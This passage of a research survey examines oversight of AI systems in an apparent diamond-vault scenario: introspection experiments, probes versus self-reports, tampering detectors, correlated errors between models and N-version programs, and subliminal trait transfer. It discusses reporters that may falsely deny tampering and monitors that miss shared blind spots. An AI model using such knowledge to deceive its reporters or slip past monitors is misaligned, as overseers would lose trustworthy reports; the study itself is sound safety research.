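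The models that Zou and colleagues tested were also unreliable. On average, they identified the right position in 44 to 66 percent of altered runs, even though the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in an earlier round. When the positions were labeled with shuffled digits, LLaMA-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" on only 13 percent of the unaltered runs and falsely reported a change on the rest.

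### Detecting a change or detecting something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that most tests of introspection do not rule out simpler explanations. They set two conditions for a report to count as introspective. First, it must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain, which they call privileged access. Second, it must come from a representation of those states, not directly from the ordinary computation that the states belong to. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some activation grew too large would detect many changes but fail the second condition.

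Some earlier experiments fail even the first. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted texts into two groups according to a model's activations and found that the model could learn to predict the groups from examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, and these predicted the groups as well as the model did. When they built groups that were unrelated to the texts' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common group. So the model may have been sorting the texts by their content, as a human simulator would.

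Concept injection meets the first condition because it doesn't change the text. Singh and colleagues object that an injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a correct "yes" might mean only that the model detected something odd. They added a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations unchanged but uses a prompt telling the model that it is obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reported an injection rarely on normal runs and often on injected ones, which matches Lindsey's result. But both models also often reported an injection after the misleading prompt.

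This might have happened because the models had no better option, so Singh and colleagues let them choose between a manipulated prompt, altered activations and neither. Llama-3.1-70B did little better than guessing and usually chose altered activations. Qwen3-32B mostly chose neither. Singh and colleagues conclude only that existing tests don't establish introspection, and they think training could probably teach a model the distinction.

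Zou and colleagues instead consider detecting an unusual internal state a form of introspection if the report depends on that state, does not rely on text the model has already written and isn't just a direct translation of the state into words. For a vault, the practical consequences matter more than whether this counts as introspection. A reporter that responds to any unusual internal state could catch some tampering that no person would notice. But it would also raise an alarm when the vault's AI shoots down a swarm of tiny robots, and it would miss tampering that leaves the AI's internal state looking ordinary.

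*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) adapts the test to models that process images. The experimenters show the model a plain gray image while injecting a concept, and the model has to state separately what it sees, whether they injected a concept, and which one. A reporter in the vault has to make a similar distinction, between a diamond on the pedestal and a diamond that exists only in the signal.

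### Questions that change the state

A model that reports injected changes well may still report poorly on states that arise by themselves. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared probes with models' reports in ordinary conversations. They trained probes in eight models for four states, such as happy versus sad and bored versus interested. After each turn, they asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9.

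The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores measured just before the question. A probe score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. When Martorell and Bianchi read the probe after the question, at the point where the model begins its answer, the difference in ratings rose to between 0.09 and 0.33 standard deviations.

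The question itself had changed the activations, moving the probe's score by about 3 standard deviations compared with the same point before an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous answer moved the score just as far, so the effect did not depend on asking about feelings. If a developer reads the detector after questioning the reporter, the two may agree about a state that the question helped to create. Reading the detector first avoids this problem, but the reporter may then describe a different moment from the one the detector measured.

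Martorell and Bianchi also pushed the activations along a probe's direction, and the model's rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the models do use this information. But the rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the probes for other states in only 9 of the 32. In LLaMA 8B, for example, the happiness rating followed the interest probe much more closely than the happiness probe. Testing only one probe against one question would have shown a correlation but missed this mix-up. These results did not clearly improve with model size, although the largest model had only 27 billion parameters.

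### Reports that share a cause with behaviour

A model can describe itself accurately without introspecting. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer because it learned this from its training data, without examining its own architecture. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested whether one can distinguish such reports from introspective ones by looking at which parts of a model produce the report and which produce the behaviour it describes.

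Atkinson and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, chooses between washing machines according to five hidden weights for properties such as price and noise. The training data included the choices but not the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights behind the model's choices and, in a separate conversation, asked the model to state them. After 1,000 training steps, the estimated weights already had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, but the stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the estimated ones. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, so the model had learned to describe its choices accurately without any training on descriptions.

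Atkinson and colleagues then used the early and late versions for a comparison:

1. Freeze both versions, and train a small set of additional weights on top of each, so that it learns the preferences of one new character.
2. Keep the pairs in which both models choose well, but only the one built on the late version describes its choices accurately. This left 32 pairs.
3. Estimate how much each part of the additional weights contributes to the choices, and how much it contributes to the self-reports.
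4. Calculate how similar these two lists of contributions are, on a scale where 1 means that they have the same pattern and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported on themselves accurately and 0.08 for those that reported inaccurately. In the accurate models, contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate models, contributions to the choices peaked at layer 49, which may be too late for the mechanisms that put preferences into words.

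Atkinson and colleagues then checked these estimates by switching on only the additional weights with the largest estimated contributions to one task and measuring how much of the other task's behaviour returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer groups of weights to recover the same share. This is fairly direct evidence that these models' reports and choices have a common cause.

The similarity score is less useful for judging a single model because it varied widely within each group. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen accurate model would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82 percent of the time. Atkinson and colleagues therefore claim only that the score can distinguish groups. They regard a high score as good evidence that a model's report is accurate, but a low score as weak evidence that it isn't, since a model might produce accurate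 reports by another route. All the accurate models were built on the late version and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so other differences between the versions may have affected the score. The five fixed weights for washing machines are also much simpler than anything a reporter would have to describe in the vault.

A shared cause ties the report to the computation it describes, including any mistakes in it, as with a direct translator.

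Experiments on self-prediction also suggest that a common origin can give a reporter access to information beyond a model's outputs. In 2024 work that Singh and colleagues discuss, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even though the second had the same information about that behaviour. The first model therefore apparently had access to something that its outputs didn't reveal.

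A model's advantage in reporting on itself need not come from insight into its own workings. Singh and colleagues point out that the model could simulate what it would do, as a person might answer "what would you say if someone asked you this?" by imagining the question. Other work that Atkinson and colleagues cite found that when models judge sentences, this advantage comes largely from the similarity between the reporting model and the model it reports on, so a closely related model should do almost as well. A reporter that shares the predictor's weights might therefore be good at anticipating what the predictor will do, but that is a different task from reporting whether the diamond is there.

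### What a mismatch shows

Suppose a probe flags tampering but the model reports that nothing is wrong. The model may be using information about the tampering elsewhere in its computation while reporting it falsely, or that information may be unable to affect its report. The probe may also have learned to detect something other than tampering.

The experiments with altered activations provide the most evidence for a missing path. Ferrara's probes still found the change in later layers, and fine-tuning enabled the model to report it. Zou and colleagues could block a report by changing a few heads. A missing path makes the reporter less reliable, but it gives no reason to suspect deception. A possible remedy is to train the path on cases with known answers and hope that it carries over to cases without them.

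To show that a model knows something it denies, researchers would need to show that it uses the information in its other behaviour. Christiano and colleagues describe such a case, in which a predictor correctly forecasts the effects of an event while the reporter denies the event. The experiments by Ferrara and by Rubin and colleagues don't test this. The changes they introduced were outside disturbances of no use to the model, and the probe's success on an untrained network shows that a network can contain a detectable trace of a disturbance without using it.

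What the probes detect is also uncertain. Ferrara's probes had to distinguish altered runs from untouched ones, not from runs with some other disturbance of equal size. They may have learned to detect disturbance in general, and Singh and colleagues raise the same objection to the models' own reports. Rubin and colleagues tested probes for the altered sentence on new texts. In untrained networks, the probes still did better than chance on new numbered sentences, but fell to chance when the same sentences had no numbers.

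Repeating the comparison under different conditions can help decide between these explanations. If the probe also fires after harmless disturbances of similar size, it is probably detecting disturbance in general. If the model reports other changes correctly but not this one, the path probably exists, but something blocks it or this change doesn't feed into it. These tests require events that the researchers control, so they can't establish how a detector and a reporter behave on kinds of tampering that nobody has thought to stage.

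### Detectors without labelled tampering

Ferrara trained probes on 144 labelled cases, and Rubin and colleagues trained theirs on 288. All of these cases contained the same kind of change that the probes later had to find. A detector for undetected tampering would have no such cases to learn from. The measurement tampering benchmarks by Roger and colleagues, which include the small Python vault, are a better guide to how such a detector might perform. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but left considerable room for improvement.

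EleutherAI studied detectors that learn only what normal activations look like, as the Alignment Research Center had proposed for the vault. It again used models fine-tuned to answer truthfully for Alice but not for Bob. The detectors learned from cases with Alice and had to flag those with Bob as anomalous. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. So when such a detector contradicts a reporter, an operator can't assume the detector is right, and can't directly measure how often it is right without labelled examples of tampering for that model and task.

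## Measurements of shared errors in systems with a common origin

Software engineers dealt with shared errors long before anyone compared neural networks. In *N-version programming*, several people independently write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's output. A system with only two versions can still compare their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system that switched its signals to red whenever its two programs gave different results. Some engineers also proposed testing pairs of programs on many inputs without working out the correct outputs, because they assumed that any output both programs gave was correct.

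These practices rely on separately written programs failing independently. To test this, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set could filter out faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

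Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that this would have happened on about 127 inputs if the failures had been independent. One program from the University of California failed on 97 inputs, and a program from the University of Virginia also failed on 94 of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

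About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

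The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. It also counted a failure if any of 241 output values was wrong, so two programs that failed together may have given different outputs, which a comparison would have caught. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had done. The original paper claimed only that N-version systems may be less reliable than they would be if their versions failed independently.

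### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never influence one another. Imagine all the programs that a population of programmers might write for one specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

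P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the errors were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

Suppose a detector and a reporter have no connection with each other, but 10 percent of nights are hard. Each component is wrong on 55 percent of the hard nights and 5 percent of the easy ones, so each has an overall error rate of 10 percent. They are both wrong with probability

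0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325

That is more than three times the 1 percent that independence would give, and the error correlation is 0.25. The components' mistakes are independent on any given night. They are correlated across nights because an error by one component is evidence that the night is hard, and the other component is more likely to be wrong on a hard night.

Adding more components of the same kind helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In this example, a majority vote of three has an error rate of 6.4 percent, compared with 2.8 percent for independent errors. With a very large number of components, the majority would be right on every easy night and wrong on every hard one, so the error rate would return to 10 percent. Eckhardt and Lee proved this for any population of programs. If most of the programs fail on some inputs, extra versions make failure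 on those inputs more likely, so a modest number of versions may work best.

Testing can also remove the errors that a comparison would have caught and leave the shared ones. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may find mistakes that only one programmer makes more easily than common misconceptions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Something similar could happen in the vault, where developers correct both components on nights that people can label. The remaining errors would then fall mostly on nights that people cannot label, which are probably hard for both components.

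### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by Hugging Face with 349 models and the other, Stanford's Helm, with 71. Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how this rate varied with the properties of the two models. The first two rows of the table are percentages, and the rest are changes in percentage points.

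| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 42.3 | 60 |
| Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 12.7 | 33.3 |
| Change if both models have the same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Change if both have the same architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Change if both are more accurate than average by one standard deviation | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, accuracy mattered about six times as much as having the same developer, while on Hugging Face the two effects were similar in size. The regression accounted for 61 percent of the variation between pairs on Helm and 34 percent on Hugging Face, leaving much of it to other causes, which may include undisclosed connections between models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public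 statement linking the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that takes account of accuracy, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that models give to each option. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

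Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and every question has m options, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

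For example, if two models each give the correct one of four options an average probability of 0.7, their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum. Observed agreement can be measured without knowing the correct answers, but expected agreement can't, so CAPA can't be calculated for the nights that people cannot label.

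Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. It rose more steeply among models further trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for this training. Both studies covered only models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are much more accurate, so their errors may be even more alike.

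Shared errors affect models that judge other models. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine judges marked free-text answers from up to 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The judge Qwen2.5-72B approved 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent against 41). Across all judges, the average correlation between the score a model received and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Accurate models tend to resemble good judges, which could explain part of this correlation, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

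Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same developer, because a judge approves any mistake it would have made too. Judges underrate more accurate models because they reject correct answers to questions they get wrong themselves.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured shared forecasting errors in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers had probably been in the training data. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, taken from Mannes and co-authors, and concludes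 that the three models behave like one oracle with added noise.

### Why these figures are not interchangeable

The correlation of 0.77 cannot be compared with the correlations between right-or-wrong errors earlier in this report's examples, because both models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose half of all events happen, and two models pick random forecasts between 20 and 80 percent, without even reading the question. Each forecast has a variance of 0.03, and the outcome has a variance of 0.25. The correlation between their errors is then

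0.25 / (0.25 + 0.03) ≈ 0.89

These two models have nothing in common, yet their errors are more correlated than those Spiro measured. The figure for people also comes from different questions, so the comparison shows little unless both sets of forecasts carried a similar amount of information. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. The correlation does not capture this bias because it measures only how errors vary around their averages.

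The rate at which two mistaken models pick the same wrong answer can be high even when the models are unrelated, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If three quarters of mistaken models choose the same wrong option and the rest divide evenly between the other two, two unrelated models that are both wrong will match 59 percent of the time, almost exactly the average on Helm. The rate also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. On yes-or-no questions it is always 100 percent, because there is only one wrong answer.

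Joint failures can far exceed the number expected by chance even when the error correlation is modest. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program failed 2,297 times, another failed 936 times, and both failed on 325 inputs, about 150 times as many as chance would predict. The error correlation is only 0.22 because the less reliable program usually failed alone. For two yes-or-no components that always commit to one answer and have equal accuracy, CAPA equals the error correlation. The two measures differ when the components' accuracies differ or there are more than two options.

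None of these measures can distinguish a common origin from common difficulty. In the example with hard and easy nights, CAPA is 0.25 even though the components have no connection, because it treats all questions as equally hard when calculating expected agreement. Difficulty could also explain why similarity rises with accuracy. If better training removes all of the components' errors on easy nights and none on hard nights, each component's error rate falls to 5.5 percent, and the error correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.52. The correlation rises because the remaining errors are all on hard nights, even though the components are no more closely related than before.

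Goel and colleagues tested this explanation by grouping questions by the share of models that answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same in each group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty is not a major cause of the trend. This is reasonable evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. However, two questions that the same number of models answer correctly can still be hard for different reasons, and a wrong option can be plausible enough that many unrelated models choose it.

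The alarm misses an error that both components make, whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the components share errors because of their common origin, a developer can replace one of them. If the information they receive makes some cases hard for any component, the developer has to supply different information.

### Where the dependence comes from

Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of image classifiers and found that training the two networks on separate images raised their disagreement rate from 30.7 percent to only 35.4 percent. Each network was wrong about 34 percent of the time, so independent errors would have produced a disagreement rate of at least 45 percent, even if the networks always gave the same answer when both were wrong. Separate training images therefore closed at most a third of the gap to independence. The two training sets still came from the same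 collection, so the same images may have been difficult for both networks, or both may have learned the same misleading patterns.

Models can also inherit errors from the people who wrote their training data. Spiro sorted questions into five topics and compared the average errors of the three models with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. The errors had a correlation of 0.87 across topics, and Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases. But five topics are very little evidence, and the similarity disappeared on questions settled after the release.

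*One component trained on the other's outputs.* If a developer uses the detector's flags as labels to train the reporter, the reporter will copy some of the detector's mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured this effect by training a larger model on a smaller model's answers to two-choice questions, and a copy of the larger model on correct answers. On test questions that the smaller model got wrong and the copy got right, the model trained on the smaller model's answers was right only 72 percent of the time. On examples from its own training set, it was right 56 percent of the time. Copying doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy, since retraining on another random sample of data changed about 11 percent of answers, but the larger model clearly adopted many, though not all, of the smaller model's mistakes.

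A model can pick up a trait from another model with the same initial weights, even through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues prompted a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that contained something other than numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built on different base models.

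Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and some extra training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount t. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the student's training inputs change when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jt. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by about

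s = η Jᵀ J t

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

t · s = η |Jt|² ≥ 0

This cannot be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever inputs the developer chose. If the two start from different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer approximately Jt, and the argument fails. In a test with small image classifiers, a student learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating the teacher's outputs on images of random noise, using only outputs that did not stand for any digit. This worked only when the student started with the teacher's initial weights.

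A developer who removes every mention of tampering from one component's outputs could therefore still pass on a blind spot by training a related component on them. But the effect requires both a common starting point and training on the other model's outputs, so it is not evidence that two components share errors merely because they started with the same weights. The networks that Jiang and colleagues trained from different initial weights still made many of the same mistakes.

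Two components fine-tuned from one large model have far more in common than two that share only their random starting weights, because the base model has already learned facts, concepts and mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined several pairs of models, including two Llama models, one of which extended the other's language model to process images as well. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97 percent of the time. This is an extreme case, since developers may have changed the language part very little, but a detector and a reporter that differ only in light fine-tuning could be in a similar position.

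A probe and a reporter that read the same predictor's activations cannot recover information that is missing from them. If the activations are identical on a safe night and on a night with a theft, each component must give the same output on both nights and will be wrong on one of them, however well it is trained. If the activations differ, one component can fail without the other. Ferrara's probes detected changes in a model's activations that the same model failed to report, so components with access to the same internal state can use it very differently.

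Most real pairs combine several of these sources, and neither leaderboard study isolated them. A regression coefficient for "same developer" may reflect shared data, a common base model or training on the outputs of an earlier model, none of which the developer has to disclose.

### Using different developers or different data

The simplest remedy is to get the second component from a different source. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested this approach by repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 models in total, and asked for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs,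 compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

Using different coding tools did little to reduce shared failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 percent of those written with the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 percent of those written with different tools. The figure was also 55 percent for pairs written in different programming languages. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

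Ron and colleagues still recommend using several versions. Across all groups of three programs, a majority vote failed an average of 131 times, compared with 387 times for a single program. However, one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Of the groups of three, 68 percent never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419. Voting therefore removed nearly all the errors that only one program made, but almost none of those that several shared.

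Goel and colleagues also compared models with different architectures. Falcon Mamba and Falcon Transformer have the same developer, but Falcon Mamba does not use the transformer architecture that underlies most language models. The table gives their CAPA values and those for similar-sized transformers from the Llama and Mistral families.

| Pair | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
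|---|---|---|
| Same developer, different architecture | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Different developer, different architecture | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Different developer, same architecture | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

Pairs of models that differed in both developer and architecture had the lowest similarity in each column of the table, but training the models to follow instructions made every kind of pair more similar. Goel and colleagues suspect that data and fine-tuning matter more than architecture. The table is not enough to confirm this because it includes only one Mamba model, and the two Falcon models may also differ in other ways.

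Using a component from another source, so that its errors differ, may mean accepting lower accuracy. Suppose a reporter is wrong on 10 percent of nights. A detector that is also wrong on 10 percent, with an error correlation of 0.5, contradicts 45 percent of the reporter's errors and 5 percent of its correct answers. A detector with twice the error rate but independent errors contradicts 80 percent of the reporter's errors, but also 20 percent of its correct answers. The less accurate detector is better if a missed theft does far more harm than a false alarm.

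The more serious drawback is losing access to the predictor's internal state, because a separate developer's model usually receives only the footage or the predictor's text. In the experiments with altered activations, such a model could only have guessed. A model's advantage in predicting its own behaviour may also disappear without this access. A developer can instead give outsiders the activations and let them train a probe with their own data and methods. This preserves the access but leaves both components dependent on whatever the predictor represents.

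### Using different inputs

Different inputs can make different nights hard for each component, which different developers cannot do. Littlewood and Miller, whose work Ron and colleagues discuss, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions produced by different methods. Their extension replaces the variance in the formula for joint failures with the covariance between the difficulties that the two methods face, which, unlike a variance, can be negative.

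Suppose again that each component is wrong on 55 percent of its hard nights and 5 percent of all others. This time, 10 percent of nights are hard only for the detector, which reads a weight sensor, and another 10 percent are hard only for the reporter, which reads the camera. They are both wrong with probability

0.1 × 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.0075

This is below the 1 percent expected if their errors were independent, and less than a quarter of the 3.25 percent for components with the same hard nights. About four fifths of their joint errors have disappeared, although neither component has become more accurate.

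Real sensors rarely complement each other so well. The camera and lidar networks that Cao and colleagues compared had an error correlation of about 0.4, partly because both missed distant objects. A second sensor also costs money and has to cover the same events as the first. Because it measures the vault directly and doesn't read the predictor's inferences, it may miss a plan that the predictor has inferred but that leaves no trace on the sensor.

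### Training components to disagree

A developer who wants to keep both components inside one model can train them to use different features. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn put several output branches, or heads, on one network. Training fits every head to the labelled examples. On unlabelled examples of a different kind, it also pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, while keeping each answer's overall share close to its share in the labelled data. If two features predict the labels equally well, different heads can then learn different features. A few more labels, on examples where the heads disagree, are enough to select the best head.

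In *Agree to Disagree*, also from 2022, Pagliardini and colleagues used separate networks instead. They trained an ordinary network first and then a partner that had to give the same answers on the labelled data but different ones on unlabelled data. For a yes-or-no question, with p₁ and p₂ for the two networks' probabilities of "yes", the additional loss is

−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

If the original network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, this loss is about 1.7 when the partner outputs 0.9 and about 0.2 when the partner outputs 0.1. One test used images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and in training either half was enough to predict the label. An ordinary network relied on the digit, which is easier to learn, but the partner learned to use the photograph.

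This looks like a good match for the problem of the human simulator and the direct translator, because both fit the labelled nights but differ on nights of undetected tampering. The two heads could also read the same activations, so both would keep access to what the predictor represents. Experiments with competing image features make the idea plausible, but the researchers already knew about those features and had deliberately separated them in the unlabelled data.

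In the vault, the correct pair, a direct translator and a human simulator, might disagree very rarely. If people would miss tampering on 1 percent of the unlabelled nights, the two would give the same answer on the other 99 percent, and both methods would penalise them for that. The loss used by Pagliardini and colleagues would be lower for a network that behaves normally on labelled nights and reverses its partner's answer on all other nights. Lee, Yao and Finn's method would not favour exact reversal, since each head's answer would then determine the other's, but it might favour a head that responds to something irrelevant, such as the weather. A developer could reduce this problem by collecting a set of unlabelled nights in which hidden tampering is common, if there were a way to find them.

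As with reporters trained to differ, a conflict between such heads is a reason to investigate, not a sign of tampering. To learn which head to trust, someone has to open the vault on a sample of the nights when they disagree. That requires far fewer inspections than checking every night, but a head selected this way has been tested only on the kinds of tampering that the inspections happened to include.
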